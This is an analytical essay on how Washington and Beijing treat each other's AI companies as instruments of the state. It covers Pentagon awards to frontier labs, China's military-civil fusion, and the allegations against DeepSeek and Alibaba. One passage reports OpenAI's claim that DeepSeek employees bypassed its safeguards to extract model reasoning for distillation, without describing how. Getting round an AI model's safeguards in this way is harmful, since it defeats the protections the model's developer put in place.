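# When Washington and Beijing treat each other's AI companies as arms of the state

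## What it means to read a company's actions as its government's

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced awards of up to $200 million each to the American AI companies Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In June 2026 the same department added Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's largest technology companies, to its annual public list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. Fortune (2026) noted that the listing has few immediate legal consequences.

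American officials often treat a Chinese AI company's actions as a sign of what the Chinese government wants. They cite military-civil fusion, China's national strategy for joining its civilian economy and research to its military and defence industry. Chinese officials and commentators reason the same way about American frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, and cite the labs' contracts with the Pentagon. Attribution of state intent means inferring what a government wants from what a company does. It treats the company as a state instrument, one that carries out its government's aims.

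Sometimes a company's actions really are its government's. But calling a company an "instrument" of the state can mean at least four separate things: that the state owns it, can compel it, buys from it, or directs it. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as proof of the others. A defence contract, for example, shows that a government is a customer, but it is much weaker evidence about who decides what the company builds next.

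### What the Pentagon bought in July 2025

The awards came from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the central hub for AI projects across the armed services. CDAO (2025) announced on 14 July that the four companies would develop "agentic AI workflows" for a range of military and office work. According to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025), these workflows use semi-autonomous software agents to complete routine tasks people used to do. The office said it made the awards because of its "commercial-first" policy, under which it wanted to adopt existing products and bring in the people who built them.

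The $200 million figure is the most the Pentagon can pay under each agreement. It would pay that much only if it took up every option, and Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) pointed out that this was not guaranteed. The government was legally bound only to the obligated amount, which was far smaller. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists it as $1,999,998 each for Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC, evidently the entity through which xAI signed. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists the same amount for OpenAI, which received its award a month before the others. The four awards had a combined headline value of $800 million but initially committed the government to just under $8 million.

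The public figure for OpenAI, at least, then barely changed. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, still showed about $2.0 million obligated to the company at the end of March 2026, although the end date had been extended to June 2027. That figure may be incomplete, because the companies and the Pentagon later amended the agreements and the government has blacked out descriptions of what the amendments added.

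Each award was an "other transaction agreement". GAO (2025), the auditing office of the US Congress, describes this as a flexible contract outside the ordinary federal purchasing rules that the Pentagon can use to attract companies new to defence work. Officials told GAO that the flexibility has drawbacks, including less oversight of contractors' spending.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers, brought to light by a lawsuit, that clarify what the money bought. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting", and to exchange information with the Pentagon. The labs advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, brief it on how their models perform and forecast the risks of future models. The Pentagon may brief the labs on military missions and threats.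 Staff from all four companies join its tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through simulated crises. Anthropic's own announcement added that it would fine-tune prototypes on Pentagon data, which means training its models further on military material. Judging the relationship only by the small sums involved would underrate how closely the companies and the Pentagon work together.

### Military-civil fusion

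The Chinese policy predates the alarm about it. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a brief from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, traces it to Deng Xiaoping's attempts to make economic growth and military modernisation support each other. It was called *junmin jiehe*, "military-civil integration", from at least the early 1980s. The defence industry was the obstacle. Large state-owned conglomerates dominated it, and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, kept buying from them even where private firms may have had better products, partly out of familiarity and partly, it seems, because of corruption.

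Xi Jinping deepened the effort under the label *junmin ronghe*, "military-civil fusion", and made it a national strategy. *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (Kania, 2023), testimony to a commission of the US Congress, describes the steps. In 2017 the Communist Party created a central commission for fusion, headed by Xi, and that October it wrote the strategy into the party constitution. The authorities issued a strategy outline in 2018 but have never published it in full. The five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 named AI among the fields for joint military and civilian work. The industry ministry opened a department to promote fusion, the defence-industry administration issued directives, and provinces and cities set up bodies modelled on the central commission. Kania found it hard to tell how well these offices coordinate.

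For a private company, taking part in the policy is mostly voluntary. The company can bid for contracts on a procurement website that the PLA opened in 2015, set up a joint laboratory with a military institute, or enter a PLA competition, such as the Rocket Force's on recognising objects in images. It can also take money from investment funds. CNAS counted more than 35 that had announced a total of over $68.5 billion by 2021, although some may never have raised or spent what they announced. To work on advanced weapons, a company must obtain licences, and about 1,000 private firms held the main one in 2016. When CNAS wrote, companies with foreign investors could not get the licences, which excluded many of China's best-known technology companies.

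Take-up was low for a long time. Chinese experts estimated that about 2 percent of private high-tech firms did any defence work in 2019, mostly in supporting roles, up from less than 1 percent in 2010. More recent figures for AI alone suggest broader participation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024 and found 1,560 different organisations among the winners. This is a count of winners rather than a share of all firms, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier estimates, and CSET could not establish that the fusion policy caused this breadth.

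CNAS looked for a Chinese law that obliges companies to share technology with the military and found none, although Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, said in January 2020 that Chinese law imposes this obligation. The party constitution binds only party members, and drafts of a dedicated law on military-civil fusion, on the legislature's agenda since 2012, have stalled. Several general laws do impose vague duties. The 1997 National Defence Law provides for action against anyone who refuses "national defense obligations", but doesn't make clear what those are. The 2015 National Security Law gives every citizen and enterprise a duty to safeguard national security, and the Cybersecurity Law and the National Intelligence Law contain similarly open-ended demands.

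The lack of a law compelling companies to hand over technology protects a Chinese company less than it would an American one. CNAS concedes that the party-state can take a technology without any law if it wants the technology badly enough. But CNAS argues that officials have in practice relied on incentives far more than force, because a modern weapon depends on thousands of suppliers and nobody can build such cooperation by coercing firms one at a time. Kania co-wrote the CNAS brief, so her agreement on this point in 2023 shows that she held the same view over two years and should not count as independent confirmation.

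### Four claims in one word

Each of the four claims has examples in both countries.

| Claim | What it asserts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The state owns the company or is tied to it | The state-owned electronics group CETC is among the top winners of PLA contracts for AI (CSET) | In-Q-Tel, a defence-related investment vehicle, puts money into start-ups (CNAS) |
| Compulsion | The state can force the company to act | The internet regulator demanded user data from the ride-hailing company Didi (CNAS) | The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after it refused contract terms (The Intercept) |
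| Supply | The state buys from the company | Firms that report no state ownership won 764 PLA contracts for AI in two years (CSET) | Four frontier labs accepted the July 2025 awards (CDAO) |
| Direction | The state sets the company's aims | Baidu took on autonomous driving as a member of China's "national team" in AI (CNAS) | The Pentagon named the military problems for which labs would refine their models (The Intercept) |

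The pairs are not equally strong. In-Q-Tel's stakes are a much weaker tie than outright state ownership, and the Pentagon directs only the work it pays for, which is a small part of what any of these labs does. The "national team" is also a looser tie than its name suggests, since CNAS found its members' obligations ambiguous.

None of the four claims implies another. Anthropic is the clearest case of a company that supplied its government without taking direction from it. The Pentagon and other security agencies used its Claude models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations until the end of February 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). Anthropic then refused a follow-up agreement for classified networks because it did not ban domestic spying or autonomous weapons. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, meaning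 a supplier that endangers military systems, and barred the government from using its services.

A federal judge overturned that decision in August, ruling that the Pentagon had punished the company unlawfully, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal*. The Pentagon was still leaving Anthropic in September, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The state had put heavy pressure on a company that was already its supplier, and it still did not get the terms it wanted. It did quickly get follow-up agreements for classified networks from Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI maintains that its agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons.

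In China, the most important distinction is between the government's power to compel companies and its use of that power. Officials may never have contacted a company they could compel. CNAS found that most Chinese companies had no known deep involvement in military-civil fusion, and that forced technology transfers were not routine. This is hard to verify from outside, since a lack of evidence that a company works with the military does not prove that it doesn't. Companies also do not always obey demands. When the regulator asked Didi for its data, the company hesitated and then handed over printouts, which were harder to use than digital files. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank user data for a credit-scoring scheme. CNAS rightly warns against treating such episodes as proof of real autonomy, because delay is weaker evidence of autonomy than refusal.

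Ownership is also a poor guide to the other claims. Studies that CNAS cites found that even state-owned enterprises do not always follow party orders, and that those that do often comply only symbolically. Conversely, CSET examined the 338 organisations that had won at least two AI contracts from the PLA. Nearly three-quarters were firms that report no state ownership, so an American official who screened Chinese companies by their shareholders would miss most of these contractors.

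### How the inference goes wrong

Mirror imaging is one of two habits of mind that distort the attribution of a company's actions to its government. It is the assumption that a foreign actor thinks and is organised like one's own side. An American analyst makes this mistake by assuming that a Chinese company can respond to an unwelcome official demand by suing or calling the newspapers, as an American company more readily could.

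Perceived centralisation is the tendency to see a rival as more unified, and its actions as more planned, than they are. Chinese reporting, for example, has described the Pentagon and Silicon Valley as "hand in hand" while American security officials were lamenting the distance between the two.

Whether a company acted for its government affects what an analyst should expect next. Suppose a Chinese company releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. If officials ordered the release, it is evidence of a state plan, and an analyst should expect other companies to follow that plan too. If the company released the model to win customers from a domestic rival, the release is evidence about the Chinese market and reveals almost nothing about the government's intentions. Because the model is identical in both cases,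 the analyst has to find out who made the decision and what they stood to gain.

The same goes for American labs. An analyst in Beijing who took the July 2025 awards as proof that the labs do what the Pentagon wants would have wrongly expected Anthropic to sign in February 2026. If the analyst then took Anthropic's refusal as typical of the industry, they would have been wrong about the other three companies.

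Mistakes of this kind have already shaped policy. The first Trump administration tried to ban TikTok partly on the ground that the company was an active participant in military-civil fusion, but could produce little evidence of harm to national security, the CNAS researchers wrote in Defense One (2021). They also noted that Chinese companies had on several occasions acquired sensitive technology and covertly passed it to the military. An order of May 2020 had a different flaw. It barred students and researchers with ties to universities involved in fusion, but defined fusion as acquiring and diverting foreign technology. CNAS objected that this definition describes technology transfer in general, much of which happens through people and firms with no visible link to the fusion programme, and the order did not cover them.

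## The American case that Chinese AI companies serve the state

Christopher Ford, then a US assistant secretary of state, gave the fullest account of the American case in a speech titled *Huawei and its Siblings, the Chinese Tech Giants* (Ford, 2019). Four months earlier, the Commerce Department had put the telecoms company Huawei on its Entity List, which names organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. Ford defended that decision and applied the same reasoning to Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, which now develop leading AI models.

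Ford concluded that Chinese technology giants, though they may be private on paper, are "de facto tools of the Chinese Communist Party when it matters most". He based this on the Party's authority over business, arguing that it can place cells among the companies' staff and managers and that state-owned banks finance their expansion abroad on generous terms. A company that objects to an order can appeal only to courts that the Party runs.

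According to Ford, military-civil fusion puts that authority to military use. He said that if a technology is within China's reach and officials think the armed forces could use it, the armed forces will get it "pretty much no matter what". He cited a December 2018 article on a fusion website that China's industry ministry runs. According to the article, products from Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and others had already gone into the research, production and repair of PLA weapons. The article is better evidence than most American allegations because it comes from a Chinese official source, although the people who run a website to promote fusion have a reason to exaggerate its success.

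Ford's last premise was that Chinese companies cannot refuse government demands, because he read the National Intelligence Law and similar statutes as obliging every company to cooperate with the security services. He said Google or Facebook would almost certainly sue if the US government asked for all their user data. In another speech, archived by the USC US-China Institute, he said the US government had neither the authority nor the desire to break down the barriers between civilian and military work as China was trying to do. Anthropic's court victory over the Pentagon in 2026 supports what he said about the United States.

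The argument applies even to companies whose founders care only about research or profit, because the Party can get their work if the PLA wants it. Ford acknowledged that such help "may not necessarily occur routinely", but said it presumably would whenever the Party found it useful. Of the four claims, his argument mainly supports compulsion, with some evidence of supply. Ownership makes little difference to the argument, because he expected private firms under pressure to behave like state-owned ones.

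### How officials came to argue this

The argument started with nuclear exports. In July 2018 Ford told a nuclear conference how military-civil fusion affected American licensing of commercial nuclear technology for China. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2018) thought the speech important because the government had been applying this policy for some time without explaining it publicly. That October Ford told the US Naval Academy that military-civil fusion moves foreign technology, ostensibly acquired for civilian purposes, to the PLA. The Washington Times (2018) reported that his bureau was already working with Los Alamos National Laboratory on ways to block such transfers.

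These origins help explain the argument's form. An official deciding whether to license a reactor component for a Chinese buyer mainly needs to know whether the military could get hold of it. The buyer's own plans matter much less. By 2019 officials were using the same reasoning to describe the companies themselves. The possibility of military access can justify refusing a licence, but it is much weaker evidence of what a company is doing.

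The legal claims also became more sweeping. In October 2019 Vice President Mike Pence said that all companies in China, even foreign ones, must share their technologies with the military "by law and presidential fiat". Three months later Pompeo made the claim for which CNAS found no supporting law. In March 2020 Ford wrote in New Paradigms Forum's *The PRC's "Military-Civil Fusion" Strategy Is a Global Security Threat* that fusion had "the full force of national law" behind it.

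The State Department's *The PRC's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2020) records a more careful claim by a department official at a press briefing that month. A journalist asked for evidence that Huawei was a branch of the PLA. The official did not know of any commander or platoon inside the company, but said that Huawei "cannot escape Chinese law" and would have to hand over data if the security services asked. The official's answer was about what the state could make Huawei do, although the journalist had asked about the company's actual relationship with the military.

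In the summer of 2020, four senior officials, including Pompeo and the director of the FBI, gave a series of speeches about the Chinese Communist Party. *From Competition to Confrontation with China*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the speeches as a turning point in US policy. In November, the administration restricted American investment in companies that support the PLA, citing military-civil fusion as a reason.

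Congress first ordered a list of Chinese military companies in 1999, but the Pentagon began to compile one only after lawmakers and the first Trump administration revived the issue (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, three of China’s biggest companies*). The Pentagon added Tencent in 2025. O'Keeffe notes that it could in theory use China's military-civil fusion policy to justify listing almost any Chinese company with a presence in the United States. John McEntee, a former White House official who lobbies for Tencent, objected that by the same logic Ford and GM would be American military companies. Despite his interest in the matter, his objection has merit, because a national policy that covers every company cannot show which of them work with the military.

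Chinese leaders, meanwhile, stopped using the phrase "military-civil fusion." Xi seems to have last said it in public in 2019, according to QOSHE's *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, an essay from the magazine The Diplomat, and the outlines of the last two five-year plans omit it. The essay argues that Beijing hid the policy because American countermeasures had made it damaging to discuss. The Party constitution still names the strategy, and some provincial fusion offices still operate. One laboratory, which a civilian institute set up with the navy's submarine academy, dropped the phrase from its name but continued research useful for undersea warfare.

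Asia Times notes that the newest plan still calls for "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities", a phrase Xi has long used for the goal of fusion. This wording and the surviving offices are good evidence that the policy continues. Silence about fusion is much weaker evidence, because if an analyst treats every mention as proof of the policy and every omission as proof of concealment, no document could count against the claim that the policy continues.

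The State Department made the case again in an August 2025 report described by Asia Times. According to the department, China gains American technology through investment, joint ventures and academic partnerships, sometimes forces companies to transfer it as a condition of entering the Chinese market, and then diverts it to the PLA. By then officials and members of Congress were also making specific allegations against AI companies.

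### The allegations against DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with AI models that it said matched the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. In April the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) called the company "a profound threat to our nation's security". The committee's report made allegations about user data, censorship, copying and chips.

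DeepSeek's privacy policy acknowledges that it stores user data in China. Security researchers also deciphered code on its login page and found connections to infrastructure belonging to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. Fortune (2025) reported that neither company answered questions about this. The House Select Committee on the CCP led with the finding that DeepSeek "funnels" Americans' data to China through this infrastructure, but conceded further on that the extent of the transmission "remains unconfirmed". The evidence supports the argument that the Chinese state can compel DeepSeek to hand over data stored in China, but the committee did not show that any agency had asked for it.

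The censorship evidence is stronger. The committee cites a finding that DeepSeek's chatbot changed or suppressed its answers on politically sensitive topics in 85 percent of cases. Chinese rules require AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values", so the state is using its power over the company, and users can see the effect. This is compulsion in practice, and also a narrow form of direction, because the state decides what political content the chatbot may produce. But the rules are not specific to DeepSeek, so its compliance doesn't show an unusually close relationship with the government.

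The committee also thought it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had built its model by distillation, training it on the outputs of another model. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and had used those models to grade and filter training data. OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, so it has an interest in this account. Even if the account is accurate, it supports none of the four claims, because a private company trying to catch up cheaply would have the same motive to distill OpenAI's models whatever its government wanted.

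The committee also cited an estimate by the analytics firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia processors, including models that the United States no longer allowed Nvidia to sell to China. Smuggling chips would break American law, but evidence of smuggling would not show who had decided to do it.

As more direct evidence of a link to the state, the committee cited DeepSeek's location in a state-subsidised technology corridor, its ties to a government-backed laboratory, and its founder Liang Wenfeng's studies under a researcher whose work includes drone swarms. These associations are loose, and the committee itself found that Liang controls the company. The committee's report includes no reply from DeepSeek or Beijing.

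Two months later a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, went further in an interview with Reuters that NDTV republished as *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. The official said DeepSeek had "willingly" supported China's military and intelligence operations and was sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. The official also said the company had tried to obtain restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia, but would not say whether it had succeeded.

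The official cited more than 150 references to DeepSeek in procurement records of the PLA and the defence industry, which Reuters could not verify. Even if verified, the references would be ambiguous, because DeepSeek's models are open-weight and a tender that names the company may be for another supplier to install one. But the official also said that DeepSeek's support went beyond open access and included technology services to PLA research institutions. Such services would make DeepSeek a direct supplier, though it may have provided them without being compelled. DeepSeek and China's foreign and commerce ministries did not respond to Reuters. Nvidia said that its own review showed DeepSeek using chips it had bought lawfully.

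In January 2026, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee, wrote to the commerce secretary that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help with models that the Chinese military later used (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). Nvidia gave the help in 2024, and Moolenaar acknowledged that there was no public sign of military use at the time, according to a fuller copy of the story on LexisNexis. Procurement documents now show the PLA adopting DeepSeek's models, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, although some Chinese military institutions doubt their value. This evidence establishes that the PLA chose DeepSeek's models, but not whether DeepSeek had any part in the choice.

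### The White House memo on Alibaba

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba was providing technological support for Chinese military "operations" against targets in the United States. Trivium China's *White House memo accuses Alibaba of supporting the PLA* (2025) quotes the memo's central allegation, that Alibaba gives the government and the PLA access to customers' IP addresses, wifi information and payment records, and to AI-related services. The memo also alleged that employees had told the PLA about "zero-day" flaws, weaknesses in software that its makers have not yet fixed.

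If these allegations are true, they are the best evidence in the American case, because they describe what a company did and not just what its government could make it do. They would show that Alibaba supplied the Chinese military, but not whether it acted under orders. The US government has not published the evidence. The memo drew on declassified top-secret intelligence, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *White House says Alibaba is helping Chinese military target US FT reports*, and the White House declined to comment. The Taipei Times (2025) noted that the Financial Times could not verify the claims. The memo also did not identify the American targets, according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025).

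Alibaba called the assertions "completely false" and blamed a "rogue voice" that wanted to undermine President Trump's recent trade deal with China. Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon Cited Alibaba on China Military Aid in Oct. 7 Memo* (2025) makes that explanation less convincing. It reports that in a letter of 7 October, about three weeks before Trump and Xi agreed the deal, the deputy defence secretary told Congress that Alibaba and Baidu belonged on the list of companies that aid the Chinese military. However, the letter does not corroborate the specific assertions that Alibaba denied. The Pentagon listed both companies in June 2026, citing their affiliation with the industry ministry, according to NPR's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD*, and both rejected the designation.

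The Chinese embassy in Washington said that the United States had made accusations "without valid evidence". China's foreign ministry denied that the government had asked Alibaba to help with unlawful data collection, according to MLex's *China denies report alleging Alibaba aided military data collection* (2025). That denial does little to rebut Ford's argument, because he objected to how much Chinese law allows the state to demand.

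In a House Select Committee on China press statement, *Moolenaar* (2025), Moolenaar said that Alibaba "has no choice" but to hand over customer data and software vulnerabilities, or it would suffer as its founder Jack Ma had. He used this general claim about compulsion to support the unverified claim that Alibaba had supplied the PLA. Ma largely withdrew from public life after he criticised Chinese regulators in 2020. His treatment is evidence that the state can punish a powerful businessman, but it doesn't show whether Alibaba gave the PLA anything.

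### Party committees, state money and meetings with leaders

American officials also point to the presence of the Party and the state inside companies. A Party committee, or a cell in a smaller firm, organises the Party members who work there. Ford said the practice had expanded under Xi and was spreading even to foreign-owned companies in China. A committee gives the Party a channel for its demands, which supports the claim that the Party can compel companies. It would support the claim that the Party directs them only if the committee helped decide what the company builds, and Ford gave no example of that.

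CNAS thought that Party committees might make companies more compliant, but expected firms and officials to keep bargaining. The studies it reviewed found that the best predictor of compliance among private companies was whether the chief executive or the board had political connections. By that measure, the AI industry looks less closely tied to the Party than Ford's account suggests. *Built and Owned* (2026), a study by WireScreen, which sells ownership data, identified seven Party members on a list of 52 leading figures in Chinese AI, and only one of the seven was a company's chief executive. This is only a rough guide, because people can have political connections without being Party members.

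A "golden share" is a small state holding with special rights, such as a board seat or a veto over certain decisions. DeepSeek's first outside fundraising, in June 2026, produced something similar. Most investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. China's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund invested in the company directly, received voting rights and was exempt from the five-year restriction. The news site The Information reported these terms, and Reuters could not immediately verify them, according to Emirates 24/7's *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*.

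The special treatment suggests that DeepSeek could not, or did not want to, treat the state like any other investor. But the fund's stake was only 0.28 percent, while WireScreen traced 81.6 percent to Liang. The reported terms include no veto or board seat, so Liang could always outvote the fund. According to TechCentral.ie, the fund had intended to lead the round but ended up investing about $150 million, a tenth of what Tencent invested. This evidence supports the claim of ownership in the weak sense of a tie to the state, but it is poor evidence that the state directs DeepSeek. These stakes may also have changed since, because Sacra cites a report that DeepSeek raised a further $15.9 billion in October.

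Some other companies have more state money, and it is harder to see. WireScreen studied five leading independent AI developers in China, none of which began as a state-owned company. One of them, Moonshot AI, has no government body among the direct shareholders of its main Chinese company. But when WireScreen traced each shareholder back to its own investors, it found 18 government bodies with a combined 18.1 percent. The national pension fund has the largest stake, at 7.4 percent. At Zhipu, another of the five, government bodies hold 4.9 percent and Tsinghua University holds 3.5 percent.

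These figures show that a company can look entirely private and still have the state among its ultimate owners, but they are much weaker evidence that the state runs it. A pension fund that holds its stake through an investment fund probably invested for the return, and Moonshot's founder still holds 51.8 percent of the company.

The last piece of evidence is Liang's meetings with China's leaders. In January 2025 he gave Premier Li Qiang his opinions on the government's draft annual report, and in February he met Xi at a symposium. DeepSeek's official connections go back to at least 2023, when its Beijing arm was one of thirty main drafters of a national plan for data security standards, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next ‘DeepSeek Event’*. Radio Free Asia (2025), a US government-funded broadcaster, also found that Liang's hedge fund had official status as a high-tech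 enterprise, which brings tax breaks and access to subsidies. It took this as a sign of government support "at the highest level", which is a strong conclusion to draw from a tax category.

The meetings could be evidence of state direction, because a leader could use one to tell a founder what to build. But a founder could equally use one to ask for chips or looser rules, and public accounts do not show which happened. DeepSeek had already built the models that made it famous before Liang met either leader, so the meetings cannot explain why it built them. Fortune (2026) reported that Liang has since told investors he will put research ahead of quick profits and keep releasing open models. Beijing may well approve of those aims, but that would not show it had set them.

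### From "can be used" to "is being directed"

The strongest part of the American case is that the Chinese state can force companies to cooperate. If the PLA or the security services badly want something that a leading Chinese AI company has, the founder's objections probably won't stop them. Even researchers who reject much of the official rhetoric about military-civil fusion, such as Kania, accept this.

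The step officials most often skip is showing that the Chinese government uses this power. Ford assumed that it does, with the word "presumably". The House committee made the assumption more openly, writing that because outsiders cannot see how much control the state exercises, DeepSeek's outputs "must be assumed to serve Beijing's strategic interests". That may be a sensible assumption for an agency deciding whether to allow the chatbot on government devices, where a mistaken ban does little harm. But as a claim about what the Chinese government wants, it treats a lack of information as evidence.

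To show that the Chinese state directs a company, American officials would need evidence such as an instruction to the company, or a project it started or dropped because the state asked. The public evidence on DeepSeek and Alibaba contains neither, except on censorship. Classified intelligence may contain both, but nobody outside the government can check it.

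## The Chinese case that American AI companies serve the Pentagon

Chinese writers who accuse American technology firms argue that the firms win government support by warning about China, take military contracts and lend their executives to the armed forces, so they cannot claim to be neutral commercial suppliers. These accusations start from the companies' own choices, whereas the American case starts from the Chinese state's power to compel companies.

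Zhao Minghao, a professor of international studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, made the case most forcefully in *Silicon soldiers of fortune* (2025). He thinks the United States now has a "tech-security complex", a successor to the Cold War alliance between the armed forces and weapons makers. He argues that technology companies and their investors profit from rivalry with China, as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman did from the Soviet threat, and so have an interest in sustaining it.

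Zhao's main example is the Hill and Valley Forum, which connects Silicon Valley with the government. Jacob Helberg, who led its creation, called it "a coalition to win the second Cold War with China". President Trump picked Helberg for a senior State Department post. Zhao adds that Silicon Valley figures such as the investor Peter Thiel and Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, have funded JD Vance's Senate campaign, backed Trump and pushed for a ban on TikTok.

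Shi Bowei, who teaches at the Communist Party's school in Zhejiang province, argues in *The rise of the US 'digital-military-industrial complex'* (2025) that modern armed forces depend on commercial data and algorithms, so the Pentagon has to go to the firms that have them. In 2015 the Pentagon opened a Defense Innovation Unit in Silicon Valley, which had awarded about $1.2 billion to more than 320 start-ups by September 2022. The start-ups advertise "national security" as a feature of their products. Shi does not find this surprising, because federal agencies shaped Silicon Valley from the 1950s onwards and its antiwar period came later.

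This accusation differs from Ford's, which rested on compulsion. In Zhao's account, the companies and the government want the same things, partly because the companies persuaded the government to want them. Shi even thinks that technology firms have more bargaining power over the Pentagon than older contractors had. If they are right, an analyst in Beijing could still learn something about American policy from a company's actions, but would be wrong to assume that Washington had planned them.

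Neither Zhao nor Shi mentions OpenAI or Anthropic. Zhao names Palantir, Anduril and SpaceX, and Shi discusses large firms such as Microsoft and Google alongside start-ups that sell mainly to the military and intelligence agencies. Their claims about a company like Anduril may not apply to a frontier lab, where military work is a small part of the business.

Global Times, a newspaper in the Party's People's Daily group, had made the link to the labs earlier. In January 2024, Zhao Juecheng and Ren Zhong reported in *警惕!美军动向* ("Beware! The US military's moves") that OpenAI had loosened its ban on military use, and called this the tip of an iceberg. They described a "revolving door" between the industry and the Pentagon: a former head of machine learning at the ride-hailing company Lyft ran the Pentagon's AI office, an Apple executive had taken over the Defense Innovation Unit, and Google's former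 chief executive Eric Schmidt had become a Pentagon adviser. In their headline they called the relationship *goulian*, or collusion, but they also quoted a Financial Times report that some technology companies were pulling back from military work.

Most of their evidence came from American and British outlets, including The Intercept, Wired and the Financial Times. The idea of a "complex" also has American versions. González criticised the same trend in *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex*, a report published by Brown University, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) uses a nearly identical name for it. Many of the facts in the Chinese case are public and American critics draw similar conclusions, so it would be wrong to dismiss the case as propaganda. But a Chinese article that repeats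 American reporting does not independently confirm it.

### Technology executives in the Army Reserve

In June 2025 the US Army created Detachment 201, a reserve unit for senior technology executives, and made four of them lieutenant colonels. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief then advising the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Shi called the unit "a symbolic merger of commercial tech leadership and military roles". The Army itself said in *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) that it had designed the unit to "fuse cutting-edge tech expertise with military innovation", which sounds much like the policy that American officials condemn in China.

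The executives have more modest duties, serving as part-time advisers while keeping their civilian careers. According to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026), the first four advised on munitions supply chain data, investment in the Army's industrial base, and strategies for autonomous systems and countering drones. In June 2026, the Army commissioned three more officers: the chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, a venture capitalist, and a co-founder of Facebook's AI research group who later worked at Reddit. None of the three came from a company that had won a July 2025 award, and by then Weil was no longer OpenAI's chief product officer.

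Detachment 201 is good evidence of a close tie between the industry and the Army. An executive who advises generals learns what the Army might want to buy, and may start to see their employer's products in terms of the Army's needs. But by the Army's account, the executives advise the Army, and no public evidence shows the Army using them to tell OpenAI or Meta what to build. American officials who cite Party committees in Chinese companies have the same problem, because in both countries the state has a channel into the company but outsiders rarely know what is communicated through it.

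### Reactions to the Pentagon's contracts

The July 2025 awards seem to have drawn very little official reaction in China. Any comment at the time from the foreign ministry, the defence ministry or PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, is hard to find.

Chinese business media covered OpenAI's Pentagon award. In *OpenAI's $200 Million Pentagon Deal Signals Deepening Silicon Valley Pivot*, an article for the technology site TMTPost, zhangxinyue (2025) claimed that government demand had become "a financial lifeline" for many AI companies. If so, the labs would depend on the Pentagon, which would make them easier to direct. But the award is poor evidence for this claim, because the Pentagon had initially committed only about $2 million to OpenAI, far too little to sustain a frontier lab.

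On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to run their AI on its classified networks. It soon added Oracle. In *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, Martin (2026) attributed Anthropic's absence to its dispute with the Pentagon over safety restrictions.

Some Chinese outlets treated such deals as ordinary business news, presenting the labs as suppliers with a large new customer. The financial newswire Cailian Press listed the seven companies and quoted the Pentagon's statement in *美国防部与7家AI公司达成协议* (2026). In September the technology site IT Home reported in *美国五角大楼部署定制版ChatGPT和Grok AI助手* (2026) that the Pentagon was adding versions of ChatGPT and Grok to its internal network for routine unclassified work. It also reported that the Pentagon does not allow either model to be used in combat or for targeting, and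 that the companies will not train on government data.

The most careful Chinese analysis, *Drawing the Line* (2026) from Fudan University's centre for AI governance, argues that the Pentagon gains power over each lab by using several at once, because no single company can then impose its own rules on the military. The paper cites a Reuters report on Google's classified agreement, which allows its AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose". Under the agreement, the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without proper human control, but Google cannot veto the government's lawful operational decisions. The paper concludes that a lab's published ethics might not become limits that anyone can check on a classified network.

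This is the strongest version of the claim that the Pentagon directs the labs, because it does not depend on what their executives want. But it concerns only how the military uses a model after buying it, and a government can control that without deciding what the lab develops next.

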